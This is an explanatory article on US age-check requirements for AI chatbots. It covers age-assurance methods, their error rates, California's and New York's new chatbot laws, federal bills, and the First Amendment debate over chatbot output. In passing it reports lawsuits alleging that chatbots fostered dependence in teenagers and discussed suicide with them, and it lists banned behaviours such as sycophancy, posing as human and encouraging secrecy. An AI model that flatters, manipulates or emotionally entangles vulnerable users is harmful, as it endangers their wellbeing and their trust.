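# Age Checks for AI Chatbots: Free Speech Law, Accuracy and Privacy

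## What is age assurance, and why are chatbots being asked to do it?

Age assurance is any method of establishing a person's age, or whether they are over a certain age. Bars and shops do this when they check a customer's face or driving licence before selling alcohol. Most websites only asked users to tick a box until governments began to demand more. Germany has required age checks for online pornography since 2002, the United Kingdom now requires them too, and Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media in December 2025 (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, 2026). In the United States the newest target is the chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that holds a conversation in text or speech. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, several of which would make companies find out which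 of their users are minors (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). There are doubts about whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, allows such laws, and about whether the checks work.

### Four methods

ChatGPT uses all four of the common methods, so it can serve as the example for each.

In self-declaration, the user states an age and no one checks it. ChatGPT uses this method when it collects a date of birth from a person opening an account.

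Age verification establishes age from an authoritative document or an official record. A ChatGPT user can upload an identity document to Persona, an outside company that OpenAI uses to check identities. Often the user must also submit a selfie or a short video to show that the document is theirs. A bank, a mobile operator or a government agency that already knows the user's age can also confirm it, without the user showing a document.

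Age estimation uses a physical or behavioural characteristic, usually the face. The user takes a selfie, and software trained on many photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. This method requires no identity documents, which especially helps younger people, many of whom have none.

Age inference draws a conclusion about a user's age from other information, such as account activity. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals its system uses: the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The system can move an account into the teenage version of ChatGPT even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

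Authors define these terms differently. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, include how a person interacts with a service under estimation, and keep inference for things like account records. Lueks and colleagues restrict estimation to the body (face, voice, movement) and put all traces of behaviour under inference. The second usage suits chatbots better, because it puts the contents of a conversation in the same category as the hours at which it took place. "Age verification" is the term used most loosely. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on children's age assurance and found it used for document checks, estimates by algorithm, ages that users simply stated, and even a bare access rule. So readers who see a headline about an "age verification law" may learn very little about what anyone will have to hand over.

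Companies tend to combine methods. Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, looks at account data first. Users it flags as possible minors can dispute this by taking a selfie, and Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie fails, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. This fallback sequence spares most adults the most intrusive step.

### Two kinds of error

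Any check that sorts people into adults and minors can go wrong in two directions.

| | The check passes the user as an adult | The check treats the user as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| **The user is a minor** | False accept | Correct |
| **The user is an adult** | Correct | False reject |

New York's rules on age checks call a false accept a "false positive" and a false reject a "false negative". Some other writers swap the two terms, so it helps to check how a document uses them.

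With any one age-estimation system, an operator who lets fewer minors through also refuses more adults, and vice versa. Suppose a system's estimates are right on average but vary around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, and that it passes anyone who appears to be 18 or over. A person of exactly 17 then has a 37% chance of passing. Raising the pass mark to an estimated 21, known as a padded threshold, cuts that chance to 9%. It also raises the chance of wrongly refusing a 19-year-old from 37% to 75%, and a 25-year-old from 1% to 9%.

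Reducing both errors at once requires a system whose estimates vary less. That is hard with so many users close to the threshold, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old look much alike. Lueks and colleagues note that accuracy tends to be poorest for teenagers and young adults, the people the checks need to tell apart. Fallback methods admit adults whom the first method wrongly rejected, but they also give every minor another attempt.

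A false accept leaves a child in the adult version of the service, while a false reject denies an adult something lawful or makes them submit a face scan or passport to get it back. The constitutional question comes from this burden on adults.

### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment forbids the federal government to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that prohibition to the states. It does not apply to private companies. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters and would introduce age assurance (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Nobody could challenge that decision under the First Amendment, but a state law requiring the same thing could be challenged if a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, which is disputed.

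When a law restricts protected speech, whether a court upholds it depends heavily on the standard of review the court applies. To choose the standard, the court first considers whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on chatbots discussing sex with minors would be content-based. A content-neutral law applies regardless of what anyone says, like a limit on the volume of loudspeakers in a park.

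Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, so a challenger who can point to a gentler measure that would work as well, such as parental controls, will usually win. Content-neutral laws that burden speech face intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not prove that it chose the least restrictive option. Laws that burden no protected speech, including most regulation of business, face rational-basis review. They need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the burden is on the challenger, who nearly always loses.

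Minors have speech rights of their own. The Supreme Court upheld schoolchildren's right to wear armbands protesting the Vietnam War in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The main exception is for sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court let a state ban the sale to minors of sexual magazines that adults could buy. A legislature defending a chatbot law therefore has to explain what the law keeps from children and why, since it is not enough that the law limits only children.

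### How the lawsuits work

Companies and their trade associations usually sue before a law takes effect, and they usually bring a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole, rather than an as-applied challenge, which attacks only its application to one party. Facial challenges have become harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two cases about social media laws because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. For a chatbot law, that could mean separately examining how it applies to tutoring programs, customer-service assistants and simulated romantic partners.

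Because a full trial can take years, challengers also ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the case proceeds. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to succeed, whether it would suffer harm that money could not later repair, how the hardships to each side compare, and what serves the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of success tends to decide the outcome. The ruling is still a prediction based on limited evidence, and an appeals court may suspend it within weeks. Much of the case law on online age checks consists of such predictions.

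In a different kind of case, families and state officials sue chatbot companies for damages or penalties under negligence, product liability or consumer protection law. The companies may raise the First Amendment as a defense.

### Why chatbots

Chatbots reached children quickly. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Most of this use was ordinary. Of the teenagers surveyed, 57% had used chatbots to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork, while 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

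Younger children also use chatbots, although the leading ones officially require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, puts use at 36% among 9-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds. The use among children under 13 suggests that asking people to declare their own age does little to keep younger children out. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, but its figures for teenagers are not far from Pew's.

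Estimates of how many children confide in chatbots are much less certain, because they depend on what the survey asks. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a separate survey of 1,204 children in March 2026, found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. An earlier Common Sense survey found that 72% of teenagers had tried an "AI companion". The researcher Jacqueline Nesi, cited in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, cautions that this number may be somewhat inflated if teenagers took the question to include any chatbot. It probably is, given Pew's figure of 16%. The highest figure for use of any kind, 90%, comes from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

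That survey also found that young people who turned to AI when in distress had worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that it is impossible to tell from the data whether chatbot use contributes to these problems or students who have them are more likely to seek out chatbots.

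Individual deaths have influenced legislators more than surveys have. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* recounts that his mother, Megan Garcia, later found he had formed a relationship with a Character.AI character. She sued Character.AI and Google. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. According to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), ChatGPT repeatedly suggested a help line to Raine, but he got past its safeguards. In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, filed another suit against OpenAI through lawyers including Tech Justice Law (2026). The complaints are allegations, and each gives one side's account of a death that may have had several causes.

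States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight mainly allege that the company called harmful products safe. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

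Chatbots also differ from the websites for which governments first wrote age-check laws. A chatbot composes its text for one person, in reply to what that person has just typed. Many chatbots keep information between sessions, so they appear to know a returning user, and companion chatbots simulate a continuing friendship or romance. Lueks and colleagues point out that keeping harmful material from children requires classifying both the content and the users, then matching the two. A film board can rate a film before anyone sees it, and a pornographic site contains only adult material. A chatbot's conversations cannot be rated in advance, and the same chatbot can produce both algebra help and sexual role-play. A company can filter replies as the chatbot generates them, but it still has to know which filter to apply, and that depends on the user's age.

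### Checking the adults

A service cannot identify its minors without checking everyone, so adults must also provide any documents or selfies it asks for. Ma and colleagues write that requiring proof of age "often means collecting identifiable data from all users". Software that infers age without asking users for anything still has to analyse adults' accounts, and adults it mistakes for minors must then prove their age another way. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, therefore treats the spread of these systems as an issue for adult consumers as well as young people.

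A company can avoid sorting users by age only by giving everyone the children's version. British data protection guidance lets companies choose between treating all users as children and finding a reliable way to tell adults and children apart. An American legislature could hardly impose the first option. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept from the general public any book unsuitable for the young, because it reduced adults to reading only what was fit for children. Sorting is the remaining option, so an adult who wants to ask a chatbot about depression, a divorce or a political cause may have to show their face or a passport before it will answer.

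## What do the chatbot laws require?

Most American chatbot laws do not require anyone to prove their age, and some ignore age altogether. New York's earlier statute on AI companions (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*) requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thinking in users of any age and refer those who show them to a crisis line. The laws that do consider age differ mainly in whether a user whose age the company does not know gets the adult version of the chatbot, a restricted version, or no chatbot at all.

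### Duties toward a known minor

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law firm ZwillGen reads this to mean that a general assistant with these abilities can count as a companion chatbot even if its maker never meant it to be one. The law exempts bots that only do customer service or similar business tasks, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-activated speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user.

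Operators have some duties to every user. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Three more duties apply only to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must tell that user that they are talking to an AI. At least every three hours, it must remind them that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, though this duty might not cover a sexual story told in words. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

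SB 243 does not require operators to find out which users are minors. If a 15-year-old enters a birth year of 1990 and the company has no other information, the three extra duties do not apply. A company that estimates users' ages may learn that some are minors and so take on those duties, while a competitor that does not ask would not. The statute does not define "knows", so it is unclear whether a software estimate that a user is probably 16 would count as knowledge.

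### Check ages, or treat everyone as a child

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it could "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. In his veto message, which the California Legislature quotes in a later analysis, he promised to work on a new bill the following year. That bill was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

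The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer relies on what the operator knows. An operator now has two options.

- It can determine users' ages. It must first try the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store supplies under another California law, and if that does not work it must use the age determination in the state's law on addictive social media feeds.
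- It can apply the children's protections to everyone. Even then, it may not relax the settings reserved for parents unless it actually knows that the user is an adult.

The second option lets adults skip the age check only if they accept the children's settings. These turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day.

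For children, only a parent with a linked account can change those settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and praising the child out of proportion to the context. If there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the operator must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is looser than the requirement reported by Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which was that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where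 practicable.

An operator that bars children altogether avoids nearly all of these requirements. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it does not have to conduct risk assessments, offer parental controls or undergo audits. Barring children may therefore be the cheapest way to comply, at least for companies with few young customers. Character.AI barred children from open-ended chats before any law required it to.

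Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue too.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. It sets no delayed date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, the default for California statutes. The new settings and content limits do not start until 1 July 2027. In the six months between, operators will have to deal with users' ages under SB 1119, but neither statute will require them to give children any protection that adults do not also get.

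### Restrictions for everyone not shown to be an adult

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted version, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), adds Article 48 to the General Business Law. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers ChatGPT as well as services built for companionship. It exempts three kinds of system: customer service bots, tools for research, efficiency or technical assistance, and systems that businesses use internally. The first two lose their exemption if they can respond on other topics, so a homework tutor that can also chat about football is probably covered.

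The law defines 12 "unsafe AI companion features":

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions; implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them; presenting outputs as its personal opinions or emotional appeals; and deceiving minors about its being a machine
- flattery or sycophancy, unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions, and putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
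- using information about the user's health or personal matters that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; and sexually explicit material
- any other feature simulating companionship, or deceptive to minors, that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

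Several of these are ordinary features of a conversation. In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a student their essay is good may be flattering them or judging it accurately. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), banned flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, so the enacted law is broader on this point. But the legislature removed the draft's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" and its provision letting injured people sue.

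An operator may provide these features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine that. The permitted methods are those under Article 45, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. The attorney general's rules set limits on error for these methods.

A "covered minor" is a user whom the operator actually knows is a minor, the same kind of trigger as in SB 243. If that were the only condition, an operator could avoid learning users' ages and offer everything to everyone. But both conditions must hold, so anyone who has not passed a check gets the restricted version. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, concludes that the law "effectively shifts the burden toward affirmative age assurance".

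If a 16-year-old fools a permitted age-check method, the operator is not liable for the mistake until it actually learns the user's age. If it learns this, for instance because the user mentions being in tenth grade and an employee reads the conversation, the first condition is no longer met and the operator must remove the features for that user. Read literally, the text is circular, since it tells the operator to check whether the user is someone it already knows to be a minor. The Business Council of New York State, which lobbies for employers, made a similar objection to an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the age-verification mandate contradicted the bill's own actual-knowledge standard. A court would probably not adopt the circular reading, because another clause refers plainly to a user's "minor or adult status".

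That clause applies whenever the attorney general's rules are not in effect. It requires an operator to use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. The operator can accept a user's own word that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. It must also offer more than one method, at least one of which either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. A passport check by an outside company that never tells the operator who the user is would meet that last requirement, although LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reported that one method must not rely on government identification. Once the rules take effect, any guarantee of a method that is anonymous or needs no government identification would have to come from them.

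An operator may use age-check information only to determine whether the user is a minor. It must delete the information immediately after trying to determine this, unless another state or federal law requires the operator to keep it.

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order the company to pay damages, give up profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. For a company with millions of users, losing a model could cost more than the fines.

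### Excluding minors

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a federal bill that would ban minors from companion chatbots. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. As introduced, it would require everyone who uses a chatbot to have an account. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the holders proved their age, check new users when they signed up, and recheck people periodically. They could use a government identity document or another commercially reasonable method that reliably separates adults from minors, but asking for a date of birth would not be enough.

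A company that found a user to be a minor would have to bar them from any AI companion it ran. The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. How many chatbots this covers depends largely on how broadly "facilitate" is read. A narrow reading would cover services like Character.AI but leave teenagers free to use ChatGPT for algebra. A broad reading would cover any assistant that comforts upset users, so teenagers would lose the algebra help too. Adults would face the age check under either reading, because it applies to chatbots generally, not just companions.

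The bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. It would create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | Article 48 (New York) | GUARD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
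| What a user of unknown age gets | The adult version | The children's version | A version without the 12 features | No chatbot |
| Must the company check ages? | No | Yes, unless everyone gets the children's version | Yes, before offering any of the features | Yes |
| What a false reject costs an adult | Extra reminders | Memory, notifications and long sessions | Any of the 12 features the service offers adults | Companion chatbots |
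| Maximum civil penalty | None; injured people can sue | $15,000 per affected child | $25,000 per violation | $100,000 per violation |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, but its duties to known minors are about to end | Takes effect in stages from January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not law |

### Which states require a check

In August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed enacted chatbot laws in 15 states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Maine, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Utah and Washington. Adam's Law and Article 48 came later but add no new states. LaCasse counts 12 states with consumer chatbot safety laws as of July, though that may be a narrower category. Both parties have backed these laws, and Republicans were the lead sponsors in Georgia, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Utah.

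Every state on the list except New Hampshire requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human, making this the most common requirement. Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require the notice every three hours for everyone, so operators can comply without knowing anyone's age. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require it every three hours for everyone and every hour for minors, so operators must either know which users are minors or send everyone the hourly notice.

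New York and California most clearly require companies to establish users' ages. Elsewhere, protections for minors usually depend on what the company knows or should suspect. Fox Rothschild found that most companion chatbot laws protect minors only when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18. Hawaii's law requires actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. These standards are somewhat tougher than SB 243's because an operator cannot ignore strong evidence of a user's age, but they do not require it to look for that evidence.

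Legislators had proposed much stricter rules. In February 2026, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) cited bills in California, Kentucky and Oklahoma that would have required age verification, and bills in Arizona, Maine and Virginia that would have banned minors from companion chatbots. Of these six states, only California and Maine were on the August list of enacted laws. Maine's law requires only that chatbots disclose that they are not human. Arizona's legislature passed a chatbot bill, but the governor vetoed it.

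DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, reported that Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16 and a bill that expands and revises California's age-checking requirements.

### Congress and preemption

Federal law could override the state chatbot laws. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also expressly displace state laws on a subject. Stricter state laws survive if Congress sets only a minimum standard, but not if it sets a uniform national rule.

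The House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), sponsored by Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican. In the Senate, the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199), from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had passed committee by August 2026. The GUARD Act had not passed either chamber by then. None of the four had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not enact before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

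The KIDS Act looks weak next to the state laws. Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists only two kinds of chatbot provision for it, compared with seven for the CHATBOT Act. One of the two is a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. If a law as light as the KIDS Act also overrode state rules, teenagers in New York would have less protection than they are due to get in January. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that passing something "sort of mediocre or weak" and then preempting the states was a "nonstarter" for people in the field.

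President Trump has tried to discourage state regulation without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told White House advisers to draft federal legislation that would preempt them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and it tells the advisers not to propose preempting state child safety protections. Chatbot laws for minors are an obvious example of such protections, so they are probably safer from preemption than other state AI laws. A First Amendment challenge is the more immediate threat to them.

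### The fight over definitions

Companies have argued over which chatbots a law covers and when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor, but they have rarely argued that there should be no legal protections for children who use chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar bills in several states. Hawaii's bill used the "reasonable certainty" standard, and Arizona's applied its disclosure rules for minors only to "an account holder who is a minor". Arizona's wording leaves out children who use chatbots without registering, as many people do. One critic called these provisions a "technical loophole" for companies that know a user is probably a minor but have not heard it from the user directly. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to the provisions, but for different reasons.

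In *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, relayed claims by parents and advocates that Google lobbyists had written Colorado's bill, which the governor later signed. The allegation comes from the bill's opponents, but Google's public position is consistent with a preference for lighter rules. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* asks Congress to require interaction guidelines, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, bans on gamified rewards, and a pause and referral when a user asks about self-harm. Companies could do all of this without checking anyone's age.

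In New York, the Business Council argued that the bill's definition of a chatbot was too broad and would "effectively ban minors" from tools they increasingly need (also quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The objection has some force because, although the law does not ban minors from any chatbot, a company that finds it too hard to remove opinions and flattery from a general assistant could decide to turn minors away. The enacted version exempts research and technical tools, which the January draft did not, but its main definition still covers general assistants. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) called the law the strongest youth AI protection in the country and said that the industry had "killed or gutted chatbot safety bills in state after state" that year.

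Some AI companies support age checks. OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law, which requires them, and Axios reported that companies were pushing for age verification legislation. OpenAI also helped shape the law. It and Common Sense Media had been preparing a ballot initiative on the subject, but halted it to go through the legislature instead. According to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 1119, the bill builds on the initiative's framework. Some of the bill's supporters, including the advocacy groups Children Now and Encode, wanted it to be stronger.

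Some opponents of age checks do not object to regulating chatbots. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, treats age verification and outright bans as mistakes, carried over from social media policy, that cut children off from a technology's benefits without targeting its risks. That criticism fits the GUARD Act better than Adam's Law, which lets children keep using chatbots and regulates how the chatbots behave. But under Adam's Law, a company still has to identify which users are children unless it is willing to limit adults to one-hour sessions and a chatbot that does not remember them.

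## Is what a chatbot says protected speech?

Companies that challenge chatbot laws will argue that a chatbot's output is speech, because a law that burdens no speech faces only rational-basis review and nearly always survives. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether chatbot output is speech. In the best-known ruling, a Florida trial judge hearing the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death declined to settle the question.

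### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Judge Anne Conway set out his mother's account of the next ten months in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and with one presented as a licensed therapist. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He grew withdrawn, his schoolwork suffered, and his parents took away his phone. In February 2024 he found it, exchanged a few last messages with that character and died by suicide.

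Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology and rehired the founders. Her claims included negligence, selling a defective product, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

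Their main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. The amendment can apply to a lawsuit between private parties because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using the state's power, as the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Character Technologies pointed to earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, by Clay Calvert, a First Amendment specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, finds a large body of cases in which courts dismissed such claims against media companies at the outset. Character Technologies based its argument on its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced, rather than on its own right to speak.

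In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead, but she agreed with Character Technologies that it could defend its customers' rights. People can usually assert only their own rights in court, though judges let sellers assert those of their customers. Conway compared the company to the beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), who challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could challenge an age-check law on behalf of adults who do not want to upload a passport.

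But the company still had to show that its users were receiving speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that they were "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that it had to explain how a chatbot resembles those media. She wrote that the defendants had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot) should count as speech.

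Conway postponed the question, citing another Florida judge who had refused to dismiss a case "in its infancy" when no binding authority settled the law. Even so, Courthouse News reported that she had said language models "are not speech", and the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, summarised the ruling as finding that the outputs lack the human intention that expression requires. Conway agreed with the company that the requirement of expressive intent comes from the test for conduct, such as burning a flag, but added that words too must be expressive to count as speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately called the ruling a "punt". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, highlighted the words "at this stage" and guessed that the defense lawyers would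 read them as an invitation to try again after the evidence had been gathered.

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, backed the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warning that early decisions about new media sometimes become "defaults" for decades. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled. Conway's order binds no other judge, and the parties had briefed the central question only thinly, so the order is weak evidence of what a higher court would decide.

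### The talking cat

Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot has no free speech rights of its own, citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983). In that case, Carl and Elaine Miles had taught their cat, Blackie, to say a few phrases, and collected money from passers-by in Augusta, Georgia. They sued when the city told them to buy a business license. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement and refused to hear any claim about Blackie's freedom of speech, because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

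Garcia's lawyers relied on the case, according to *When Chatbots Talk*, a newsletter article by Midwestern Citizen. The case does little to help them, because Character Technologies never claimed rights for the chatbot. The court also never had to decide whether Augusta could have stopped people from listening to Blackie, since the city's license applied to businesses generally. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that the First Amendment applies to chatbots but agreed that robots have no rights under it. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, it does so for the sake of the people who build or use the chatbot.

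### Does speech need a human author?

The most general objection is that language models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made this argument in a brief in *Garcia*. It also pointed out that copyright law denies protection to works that no human created, and urged courts to apply the same rule under the First Amendment.

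Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, developed the objection in a law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a chatbot's output is not the protected speech of the chatbot, its developer or its users. The chatbot has no rights. The developer is not communicating, because a system like ChatGPT can produce almost any statement, including many that its developer has never seen and would reject. Users who ask a question are not speaking when the chatbot answers, just as they would not be if another person answered. Salib accepts that people have some constitutional interest in hearing a chatbot's output and using it to speak, but argues that laws restricting the output should face less than strict scrutiny.

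Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had taken the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that the First Amendment protects AI output because the companies that create the programs have speech rights, and so do the people who read the output or use it to write. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports the argument about readers. Congress had ordered the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Foreign governments have no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the Americans who wanted to read the material. Opponents of age checks can also use the case, because the law made readers identify themselves before they could receive the mail.

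*Lamont* does not refute Salib's argument, because people wrote the propaganda in that case and meant it. The Supreme Court has not considered text that no one composed. The copyright comparison is weaker. Copyright exists to reward authors, so it does not cover bare facts or federal government publications, yet a state could not ban people from reading census tables.

### The developer's choices

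A company could instead claim that the output is its own expression. The main support for this claim is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court majority wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts into a feed is expressive, much like a newspaper's selection of articles.

Chatbot developers make choices too. They select the training text, reward some kinds of answer over others in a later stage called reinforcement learning, and write a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Corbin Barthold, a litigation fellow at NetChoice, the trade association that brought *Moody*, told the September panel that these choices determine whether a chatbot has a sense of humor and how firmly it contradicts a user who is wrong. On this view, even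 deciding how much a chatbot flatters people is expressive, and New York's new law regulates that decision.

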